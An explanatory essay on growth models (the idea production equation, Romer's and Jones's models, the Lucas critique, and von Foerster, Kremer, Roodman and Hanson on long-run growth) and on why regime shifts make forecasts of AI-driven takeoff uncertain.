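# Regime Shifts and the Validity of Growth Models for Forecasting Technological Takeoff

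## What a growth model holds fixed, and what counts as a new regime

A growth model is an equation, or a small set of equations, that relates the growth of some quantity (such as national output, population or the efficiency of AI software) to the things that produce it. Economists choose the form of the equation, estimate its constants from past data and then use it to project future values. In recent years researchers have used such models to forecast takeoff. The word can mean that AI progress becomes far faster than before or that economic growth does, and the first could happen without the second.

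Any forecast of this sort assumes that what was constant in the data stays constant afterwards. That assumption often holds. Output per person in the industrial economies has grown at a roughly constant long-run rate for so long that growth theorists build their models around the fact. But in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of models of automation, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that this constancy looks like a recent anomaly over a longer stretch of history. World growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration. An economist who had correctly fitted a constant rate to the centuries before the Industrial Revolution would still have forecast the next two centuries badly.

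A regime is a period in which the relations that produce growth stay roughly the same, and so do the constants of a model fitted to that period. A break is the date when a regime ends. It appears in data as a jump in level, a change in slope, or both. Takeoff is difficult to forecast because it is itself a break, and nearly all the measurements come from before it.

### Growth rates, doubling times and curves that run to infinity

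The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over a year divided by its size. Under exponential growth, the rate is constant, and so is the doubling time. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and one growing at 7% doubles about every ten. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the fitted curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

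Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. If speed starts at 1, it reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years, 8 after three and a half years, and infinity after four years. Someone who watched the first doubling and assumed that later ones would also take two years would predict a speed of about 3.4 after three and a half years, which is less than half the true figure.

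Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. A model can fit well over a finite range and then stop fitting, so the date of the infinity is best read as the latest date by which the model must have failed. Ord adds that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time needed to go from one AI system to a better successor shrinks quickly towards zero, a condition that the usual equations obscure. Even if that condition isn't met, growth can still be faster than any exponential.

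### The idea production equation

Much of the work on AI and growth starts from one equation, which the American economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

new ideas per year = c · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, and "new ideas per year" means the yearly increase in A. For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. L is research effort, which consists of people and, in AI, the computers they use to run experiments. The constant c sets the scale.

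The two exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the others held fixed. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas a year. Usually economists take it to be lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work; with λ at 0.5, doubling the staff yields only 41% more ideas. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Past discoveries serve as tools, which pushes φ up, but people tend to make the easy discoveries first, which pushes it down. (Ord, like Trammell and Korinek, writes β for 1−φ.)

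Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = c · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort. Suppose growth starts at 4% a year, and A then quadruples while L stays fixed. If φ is 0.5, growth falls to 2% and keeps falling. If φ is 1, growth stays at 4%. If φ is 1.5, growth rises to 8%, and A grows hyperbolically. The constant research productivity model, which economists have largely abandoned, sets both φ and λ to 1, so a given research effort always yields the same percentage growth. The semi-endogenous model sets φ below 1, so ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs ever more research effort.

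These outcomes eventually diverge widely, but they start out close together. If growth starts at 4%, one doubling of technology lowers it to 3.7% when φ is 0.9 and raises it to 4.3% when φ is 1.1. At those rates the doubling takes about 17 years, and ordinary noise could easily hide the difference.

When φ is below 1 and research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of effort. At that rate, the extra effort just offsets the growing difficulty. The model is then on a balanced growth path, where all its quantities grow at constant rates. The ratio λ/(1−φ) is called the return to research, which is the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a lasting one per cent increase in research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this return can be measured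 on a balanced growth path by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort.

Trammell and Korinek note that the standard estimates identify only the ratio λ/(1−φ), so λ and 1−φ could both be large or both be small. Suppose the ratio is 1 and research effort suddenly rises tenfold. Growth immediately becomes ten times as fast if both numbers are 1, but rises by only about a quarter if both are 0.1. Technology ends up equally far above its old path in both cases, but only the first looks like a takeoff in AI progress.

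Steady growth also need not mean that an economy is on a balanced growth path. Charles Jones (2022) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that US growth ran well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because schooling and the allocation of talent and resources were improving, and the share of effort going into research was rising. None of these trends can continue forever, so a trend line fitted to those decades would be a poor guide to the next fifty years, even though growth was steady.

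### When research effort grows with technology

So far research effort has come from outside the model. Suppose instead that better technology itself enlarges research effort, so that a one per cent rise in A raises L by k per cent. Replacing L by a constant times A^k turns the equation into

new ideas per year = constant · A^(kλ + φ)

This has the same form as before, with L fixed and a new exponent on A. Growth accelerates if kλ + φ is above 1. For φ below 1, that is the same as

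k · λ/(1−φ) > 1

This is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even if outside inputs such as human researchers and chips stop growing. If the return to research is one half, for example, k must be above 2.

Ord works through the case where k equals 1. If AI systems do all the research, research labour is the number of chips times the efficiency of the software running on them, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues treat k as the product of how much AI capabilities rise with algorithmic efficiency and how much effective research effort rises with capabilities. Capabilities could therefore improve rapidly while k stayed close to zero, if the improvements did little for research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models an economic loop,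 in which higher output funds further research. In that model, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

Growth can speed up even when the condition is not met. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which capital, which grows with output, replaces people in research, so that k is 1. With a return to research of one third, a published estimate for the economy as a whole, the loop is too weak to sustain even exponential growth by itself. Yet if population keeps growing, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from one third of the population growth rate to one half. Closing the loop multiplies the steady growth rate by 1/(1 − k·λ/(1−φ)). This multiplier is 1.5 when the product k·λ/(1−φ) is one third, as in this example, and 10 when it is 0.9, so a forecaster who checked only whether the product exceeds 1 could miss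 a tenfold increase in the growth rate.

### Three ways for a regime to end

One possibility is that a parameter changes. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ may be higher for AI than for people, since extra human effort comes in separate brains that communicate slowly, while extra computing power can go into one larger, well-integrated system. A parameter can also fall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity. It can improve by at most a factor of two, so its response to further research must fall. A change in c matters less in the long run. When φ is below 1, doubling c doubles growth at first, but the rate gradually returns to its earlier level as ideas get harder to find, leaving technology on a higher path.

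Another is that an input enters or leaves the feedback loop by starting or ceasing to grow with output, which changes k in the equations. The standard historical case is population. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which population grew in proportion to output during the long era when food limited human numbers. More people had more ideas, those ideas made it possible to feed more people, and growth accelerated. Population in rich countries no longer follows output in this way, so it has left the loop. This can happen without any change in λ or φ.

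A regime can also change when an input that was plentiful becomes the bottleneck. Ord gives the example of growth towards a ceiling, where the growth rate is proportional to the distance left. At 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of its unlimited rate, and nobody could detect the ceiling from data for that period. Halfway up, the rate has halved. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar bottleneck within research. They imagine a training process with two parts that each use compute, where AI helps improve only one. If both parts initially use the same amount, making the AI-assisted part ten times more efficient raises overall efficiency by 82%, and a second tenfold improvement raises it by another 9%. They call the result a growth spurt, because the condition for self-sustaining acceleration may hold for a time and then lapse. Natural resources could also become a bottleneck for a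 whole economy, though Trammell and Korinek, who put the resource share of income below 5% and not appreciably rising, doubt that such a limit is near.

What counts as a new regime therefore depends on the model. Kremer's equations include the effect of output on population, so they can describe an acceleration that would invalidate a model with a constant growth rate. The same equations fail when that effect weakens. A more detailed model helps only if its builders guessed beforehand which relation would change.

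### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. Their forecasting models included a Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high, and many economists concluded from it that a government could keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the fitted curve could not support that conclusion, however well it matched the data.

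In Lucas's example, each seller sees the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price goes up, the seller has to guess how much of the rise is a gain relative to other prices, which is worth producing more for, and how much is just inflation. The slope a statistician finds between inflation and output is therefore the product of two quantities. The first is sellers' willingness to produce more for a better relative price, which Lucas expected to be reasonably stable. The second is the share of a price change that sellers attribute to relative prices, which is smaller the more volatile the general price level has been. If general and relative prices vary equally, the share is one half. If the variance of the general price level then triples, the share falls to one quarter and the fitted slope halves, even though sellers' willingness hasn't changed. If inflation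 rises permanently and everyone comes to expect it, output does not rise at all.

A fitted coefficient, then, may mix a deep relation with the circumstances of its period. Lucas did not think this mattered much for short-term forecasting, because forecasters already corrected their equations for recent errors and mostly ignored data from before 1947. He thought it undermined forecasts of what would happen under a new policy. By the same reasoning, a trend fitted to AI progress might predict next year well but be worthless for predicting what happens once AI systems do most of the research.

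The same objection applies to the return to research, measured as the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the true return is 1 and technology and effort both grow at 3% a year, then the growth of effort jumps to 6%. Technology responds gradually, so the measured return first drops to one half and later climbs back to 1. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement is exact only on a balanced growth path, and they do not expect it to hold if AI pushes research off that path.

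The usual remedy in economics was to build models on "deep parameters", which *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) lists as tastes, technology and resource constraints. The essay argues that models built this way to escape the critique are still subject to it. The remedy looks even weaker for forecasts of technology, because technology is the thing that is changing. Lucas's own argument was about people revising their decisions when policy changes, and it would be a stretch to read it as a theory of technological breaks. According to a footnote, however, technological change can also shift a model's parameters, in a way that a random walk probably describes well. If so, a forecaster could not know the direction of the drift in advance.

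### AI research as an input that joins the loop

For most of the history of AI, research effort grew because companies hired people and bought chips. AI systems that do research would make part of that growth depend on AI progress itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two channels. More capable systems can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient ones supply more research labour from the same chips. The paper likens this gain in efficiency to population growth among automated researchers. The process closely resembles Kremer's model, with computing power in place of food.

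The change is one of degree, because better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, so k was not zero before. Joining the loop also does not guarantee acceleration. In Benjamin Jones (2025), the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. Scarce computing power or data could be such a bottleneck. Records from the years when AI did little research contain almost no information about k, but they may still help to estimate λ/(1−φ), provided that AI researchers duplicate one another's work about as much as human researchers do.

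## The constant research productivity model and why it was abandoned

In 1990 the American economist Paul Romer published a model that traces technological progress to the profit motive. Companies pay for research because a patent on a new design brings them income, and their research keeps the economy growing. Romer wrote the output of research as

new designs per year = δ · H · A

A is the number of existing designs, H is the human capital at work in research (roughly, the number of researchers, weighted by education) and δ is a constant. This is the idea production equation with both exponents set to 1. Dividing both sides by A leaves

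growth rate of technology = δ · H

so growth is proportional to the number of researchers. If a given research workforce produces growth of 3% a year, one twice as large will produce 6%.

The equation includes A because any number of people can use an idea at once. A patent stops competitors from selling the product, but they can still read the patent and learn from it, so an engineer today achieves more than an equally educated engineer did a century ago. Few dispute that earlier ideas help later research, but the model makes the stronger assumption that this help grows exactly in proportion to the number of ideas. If it grew any more slowly, a fixed workforce would produce ever slower growth. Romer knew this, and regarded unbounded growth as closer to an assumption of the model than to a result. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues,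 2026), the defence of the assumption was that recent history gave no sign of diminishing opportunities for research.

Romer also held the total stock of human capital fixed to keep the mathematics simple. Under that assumption, the model produces steady growth, which is what the United States had experienced. But the model also predicts that growth speeds up when the number of researchers rises, and by 1990 that number had been rising for decades.

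### More researchers, same growth

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested the prediction against historical data. The test applies to any model in which a permanent change in some variable, such as research staff or investment, permanently changes the growth rate. Under such a model, if growth shows no large and lasting change, then either the variable has not changed much or other variables have cancelled its effect. Jones thought such a cancellation would require an "astonishing coincidence".

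Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who forecasts US output per person in 1987 by fitting a constant growth rate to the data since 1880. The forecast is only about 5% too high, because growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards. But the number of American scientists and engineers in research rose roughly fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. According to Romer's model, growth should have risen fivefold too, from about 2% a year to about 10%.

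Annual growth rates are noisy, and Jones acknowledged that they allow only imprecise estimates. Average growth changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points, so the data do not rule out a doubling of growth. Even a doubling would be less than the constant research productivity model implies. If the number of researchers rose steadily to five times its 1950 level by 1987, average growth over the period should have been about two and a half times the 1950 rate. Starting from 1.8%, that comes to 4.5%, which is above the roughly 3.7% at the top of Jones's interval.

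Data from other rich countries did not fit the model any better. Growth jumped after the Second World War in several of them, including Germany and Japan, but then gradually fell. Jones thought recovery from wartime destruction might explain the pattern. The US series ended three years before Romer's paper appeared, so the evidence against the model already existed when Romer proposed it.

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) proposed the semi-endogenous model, which kept Romer's research-driven growth but dropped the assumption that growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Its long-run growth rate depends on population growth, because the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population for ever. Moving a larger share of workers into research speeds up growth only for a time, though it leaves income permanently higher. The share of US workers in research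 tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of one per cent (Jones 2002). In Romer's model, that change should have raised growth permanently.

### The variety reply and the study of single products

Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* defends constant research productivity by modifying the theory to fit the fact that rich countries did more research and grew no faster. Several other economists did the same in the late 1990s. These models share the idea that a larger economy makes more kinds of product. In the version that *New results and a model of scale effects on growth* describes, each firm does research on its own product instead of adding to a common pool, and more firms enter as the population grows. If five times as many researchers work on five times as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and improves as fast as before, so the whole economy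 grows no faster. Research productivity is then constant for every product, and national totals cannot refute the claim.

Data on single products can test the variety reply. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates research productivity for one product at a time. It mostly measures effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so that a less able researcher on lower pay counts for less. In its best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about 35% a year. By the end, the same doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, whereas the variety reply required it to stay constant.

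Crop yields also kept growing only because agricultural research expanded substantially. According to an OECD essay, broader measures of American farm technology show slowing progress, which climate and pests don't easily explain. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output by years of life saved and research effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. Research productivity fell for heart disease and various cancers, by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. They also found sharp declines among individual firms. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund applied the method outside the United States and found a similar result.

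A defender of the model could still reply that every product runs into diminishing returns while new products keep appearing. Bloom and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which existing products never improve and all growth comes from new ones. Research productivity should then be measured for the whole economy. By that measure, US research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years. The country would therefore have to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate.

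These declines rule out a φ of 1, but they are a poor guide to how far below 1 it is. Research productivity fell by about 6.7% a year in chips and 5.3% in the whole economy, yet if λ is 1 in both cases, φ was much higher for chips. The number of transistors rose more than a millionfold, or about twenty doublings, and each doubling made the next percentage gain only about 15% harder, which puts φ at about 0.8. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a return to research of 0.32. That puts φ at about −2.1, so each doubling of technology makes further gains almost nine times harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study for the view that φ is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which seems a little strong for chips.

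### What counts as an idea, and who counts as a researcher

The most thorough criticism is Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, which includes a reply from Bloom and colleagues. One complaint is that Bloom et al.'s results depend on an arbitrary unit. Growth economists define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. If each new idea in chipmaking is instead defined as adding a fixed number of transistors, ideas per researcher rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold.

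The arithmetic is right, but the two figures do not conflict. With φ at 0.8, each researcher adds more transistors every year, because φ is above 0, but a smaller percentage, because φ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues concede that ideas have no natural unit. They had already written in their paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title, and this is the question that matters for forecasting growth rates.

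A related objection applies to the medical results, which measure progress in years of life rather than percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues argue that if researchers choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, measured productivity depends only on how many people they count. Bloom and colleagues answer that if even steady linear gains take exponentially growing effort, exponential gains must take more. This settles that productivity fell, but the declines in medicine and chips remain hard to compare because they are measured in different units.

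Researchers are harder to count. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, and a narrower count by Bloom and colleagues lowers the estimated rise in research effort from a factor of 18 to a factor of 8. Guzey and colleagues also suppose that the remaining researchers now work on more kinds of semiconductor device, that the most talented have left for software, and that old companies have become slow. They find that generous numbers for each reverse the result, but they present this as a hypothetical exercise and say that constant effort since 1971 is extremely unlikely. The constant research productivity model therefore still fails for chips, but the estimate that replaces it is imprecise. Using a factor of 8 instead of 18 raises the estimated return to research in chips from about 5 to about 7.

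More fundamentally, the whole-economy result rests on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, which Guzey and colleagues call "a terrible measure of innovation". By this measure, US technology declined by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. These flaws are a good reason to distrust both the factor of 41 and the return of 0.32, which comes from the same kind of data. They are a weaker defence of Romer's model, because for the model to be right, true growth would have had to approach 10% a year by the late 1980s, with most of it missing from the statistics.

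Fort and colleagues make a different objection, using records of all US private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. They find the familiar divergence: research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But they also find that neither the link from research to patents nor the link from patents to growth has weakened. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly traded companies, which many earlier studies relied on, but even there counts weighted by quality rose. Firms whose patents grow faster still tend to have faster growth in sales per worker. The decline is in the growth that a firm's own patents do not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that firms now learn less from one another's ideas.

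Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, their result is difficult to reconcile with a φ of −2, under which each researcher would produce fewer ideas as technology advanced. It is consistent with a φ between 0 and 1. The result also suggests a possible explanation for Jones's coincidence. Research may have raised growth while something else slowed it. For Romer's model to be right, though, that other factor would have had to strengthen in step with research effort for decades.

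### Why steady growth identifies so little

Romer eventually accepted that Jones was right. In a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, which Guzey and colleagues quote, Romer said that something must offset the great increase in the number of people doing research. He suggested that it may be hard to speed up the flow of ideas by adding people, or that earlier discoveries may have used up the easy ones. In the idea production equation, the first possibility roughly corresponds to a low λ and the second to a low φ. We cannot tell which it is from decades of steady growth.

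Suppose that all the disputes about measurement were over, and that technology grows by 2% a year and the number of researchers by 4%. On a balanced growth path, the growth rate c · L^λ / A^(1−φ) is constant, so its numerator and denominator must grow equally fast:

λ × 4% = (1−φ) × 2%

This is one equation with two unknowns. It holds when λ is 1 and φ is −1, when λ is 0.5 and φ is 0, and when λ is 0.25 and φ is 0.5. All three pairs give a return to research of one half, and another fifty years of the same growth would not help determine λ and φ separately.

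A simple trend line fits equally well. Jones's hypothetical economist in 1929 would have forecast output in 1987 almost perfectly by extending such a line, without knowing anything about research. The accuracy of that forecast is not evidence that growth would have stayed the same regardless of the number of researchers.

Estimating λ requires cases where research effort departs from its growth trend. Data on firms provide limited evidence. Early in the period that Fort and colleagues studied, a 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 0.26% more patents, and by the end with about 0.48% more. Both elasticities are well below 1. But they are correlations within firms, not measured effects of a deliberate change in spending, and they miss much of the duplication between competing firms, which is a large part of what λ is meant to capture.

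### A tenfold jump in research effort

Three models of the same economy all give today's growth rate of 2%: a fixed trend, the constant research productivity model with δ chosen to match, and a semi-endogenous model with λ = 1 and φ = −1. In this thought experiment, research effort jumps tenfold overnight and then continues growing at 4% a year.

| Model | Growth just after the jump | Growth ten years later | Technology ten years later (today = 1) |
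|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | 2% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Constant research productivity | 20% | 30% | 11.7 |
| Semi-endogenous (λ = 1, φ = −1) | 20% | 5% | 2.4 |

A tenfold jump in the number of researchers has no effect on growth in the fixed-trend model, because that model doesn't include research. In the constant research productivity model, the jump makes growth ten times faster, and growth keeps rising as more researchers are added. This model is implausible even before the jump. If growth is 2% today and the number of researchers grows at 4% a year, the model implies that growth was only 1% about 17 years ago and will be 4% about 17 years from now. Jones's evidence also counts against the model, because it shows the number of researchers rising without a matching rise in growth.

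In the semi-endogenous model, growth also starts at 20%, but each advance makes the next one harder. Growth falls to about 15% after one year and 8% after five, and eventually returns to 2%. A tenfold rise in effort still leaves the level of technology permanently higher. After ten years it is already twice what it would have been, and in the long run it is higher by a factor of 10^(λ/(1−φ)), which here is the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

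It would be hard to tell the second model from the third using only the first few months of data after the jump. Data from before the jump would easily rule out the second, but could not distinguish the third from related models with the same return to research. In one such model, with a λ of 0.25 and a φ of 0.5, growth rises only to 3.6%, and after ten years technology is 15% above its old path rather than 99%. The final gain is the same 3.2-fold, but it takes far longer to arrive.

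Jones could reject Romer's model because research effort had risen a great deal while growth had stayed steady. If the number of researchers had stayed level, the model would have correctly predicted steady growth, and economists might still believe it. Its successor has been tested only against gradual increases in effort. A fivefold rise between 1950 and 1987 is a little over 4% a year, and even the 18-fold rise in chip research is less than 7%. AI could multiply research effort tenfold within a few years, and the estimates of λ and φ don't come from any period of such rapid change. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, predicts that the return of 0.32 will drift towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ may be higher for AI than for people, which would imply a larger immediate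 response, and past growth gives little basis for choosing between these two views.

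## The long history of population and output: one accelerating curve or several growth modes

Economists estimated λ and φ from about a century of steady growth in the richest countries. Records that go back thousands of years are much rougher, but they contain large changes in the pace of growth, and some researchers have fitted growth models to the whole record at once. Most have used world population, or estimates of world output that other scholars derived from it. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output grew only about as fast as population.

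### A forecast of infinite population in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the constants they found:

population in year t = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the fitted equation, population becomes infinite in late 2026. Because the exponent is close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left until then halves. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it reaches 1% with 99 years left and 10% with about ten. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date as Friday, 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a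 joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that exponential growth assumes the members of a population don't affect one another's growth. Two populations that each grow at 1% a year would still grow at 1% if they merged. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy one another's innovations, which speeds it up. Von Foerster and his colleagues based their curve on the assumption that copying and cooperation outweigh competition, so that a larger population grows faster.

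The table compares their curve with rounded United Nations figures.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | about 4 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The forecast still looked good in 1975, although population growth had already peaked. *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (Keyfitz, 1977) reports that world population was just passing 4 billion that year, which was about a tenth above the curve. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), the growth rate reached 2.1% a year in 1968, when the curve's rate was only 1.7%, and has since fallen by half. It dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, but population was far enough ahead by then that the curve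 took about twenty years to catch up. *Papers on World Population* (Umpleby) lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, although population was growing at about 1.8% that year and the curve at 2.5%. Population was still slightly ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, as *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) points out. By then it was growing only half as fast as the curve.

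This lag probably explains why accounts differ on when the equation failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter only around 1993, whereas *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. The population growth rate left the curve in the 1970s, but the population level didn't until the 1990s. Because the level is the sum of all past growth, anyone who checks a growth forecast against levels alone will notice a break late.

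DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that world population is about 8.3 billion in late 2026. Cohen attributes the forecast's failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but unfair to its author. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who knew von Foerster, describes the forecast as tongue-in-cheek. Its purpose was to persuade people to control population growth before the planet's limits did.

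### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Michael Kremer's 1993 model gives the hyperbola a firmer basis. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and that population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. Technology therefore advances faster when there are more people, and its advances allow the population to grow further.

Suppose output is A · P^(2/3), where A is technology, P is population and land is fixed. Output per person is then A / P^(1/3). If output per person stays at subsistence, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. In the simplest case, where λ and φ are both 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to P. Population grows three times as fast, so its growth rate is also proportional to P, and it follows a hyperbola much like von Foerster's.

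Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Acceleration is self-sustaining when k · λ/(1−φ) > 1, where k is the percentage by which research effort rises when technology rises by 1%, and λ/(1−φ) is the return to research. Here k is 3, so the return to research only has to exceed one third.

Kremer tested the idea by estimating how strongly the population growth rate depends on the level of population, using estimates from a million years ago up to 1960. Roodman gives the result as an elasticity of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, so a doubling of population goes with a growth rate about 2.3 times as high. In von Foerster's curve the elasticity is 1.01, so the growth rate roughly doubles when population does.

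Kremer stopped at 1960 because fertility began to fall around the world soon afterwards. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Income per person had also risen above subsistence, so one of the model's two assumptions no longer held. The other assumption, that more people produce more ideas, may have stayed true.

### Roodman's random process

World output is arguably a better measure than population of the capacity to innovate, and it has not slowed as much. Roodman took estimates of it from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fitted an equation that allows for chance. Informally, it is

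growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, and s and δ are constants. B is the elasticity that Kremer estimated for population. A momentary shock to Y changes all later growth, so one simulated history may take off thousands of years before another that started from the same point. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so growth rises by about 46% when output doubles.

Roodman hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but his model makes it almost certain. Starting from output in 2019, half the simulated histories reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. Real output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE, so the fit looks excellent.

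Roodman got a different result from a stricter test. He refitted the model using only the data before a given date, simulated output up to that date and noted the percentile of the real figure among the simulations. He did this for 14 dates. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one to the next. But the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and three such results in a row among 14 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The four figures since 1990 were all low. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than earlier history would suggest, and since 1990 it has grown more slowly and steadily.

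The growth rate is again the more revealing check. Without the shocks and δ, Roodman's curve has world output growing at an annual rate of about 1.8 divided by the number of years left before 2047. That gives 6.5% for 2019 and nearly 9% for 2026, while the actual rate is about 3%. The same kind of gap opened in population growth in the 1970s.

The date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity also depends on the data and the period. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimate 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits only the years from 1700 to 2000 and gets 2030 for population. Johansen and Sornette interpret the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. They note that population growth peaked around 1970, some 80 years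 before their date. If so, a hyperbola can stop fitting the data several decades before it reaches infinity, and the fitted date is little help in predicting when the break will come.

A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought it natural for models of early growth to stop working at some point, and saw no reason to ponder it for long. Roodman, however, takes the model's predicted infinity as evidence that the world economy is unstable, and thinks it could either surge or collapse. In his simulations with several inputs, steady growth essentially never occurs unless the modeller fixes the growth of some input from outside instead of letting it depend on output, which makes the steady growth of the past 150 years the harder fact to explain.

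### Hanson's growth modes

Roodman's three consecutive high results suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a break in the growth pattern rather than a fluctuation around a smooth curve. The economist Robin Hanson had already built a model on that view. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the past two million years as three modes of growth, each with a constant doubling time.

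| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

To join an old mode x to a new mode y, Hanson used the formula

world output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two growth modes are added together. If a is large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever is bigger, and if a is close to 0, the change takes centuries. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Improvements in farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better technology, so the two grew together for a long time.

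This model misses the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and goes to infinity in 2004. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because the growth-modes model uses eight fitted constants for 54 data points and a hyperbola uses about three. Nobody knows world output in 5000 BCE to within even 10%, so some of the extra precision may come from matching the guesses of the scholars who compiled the series.

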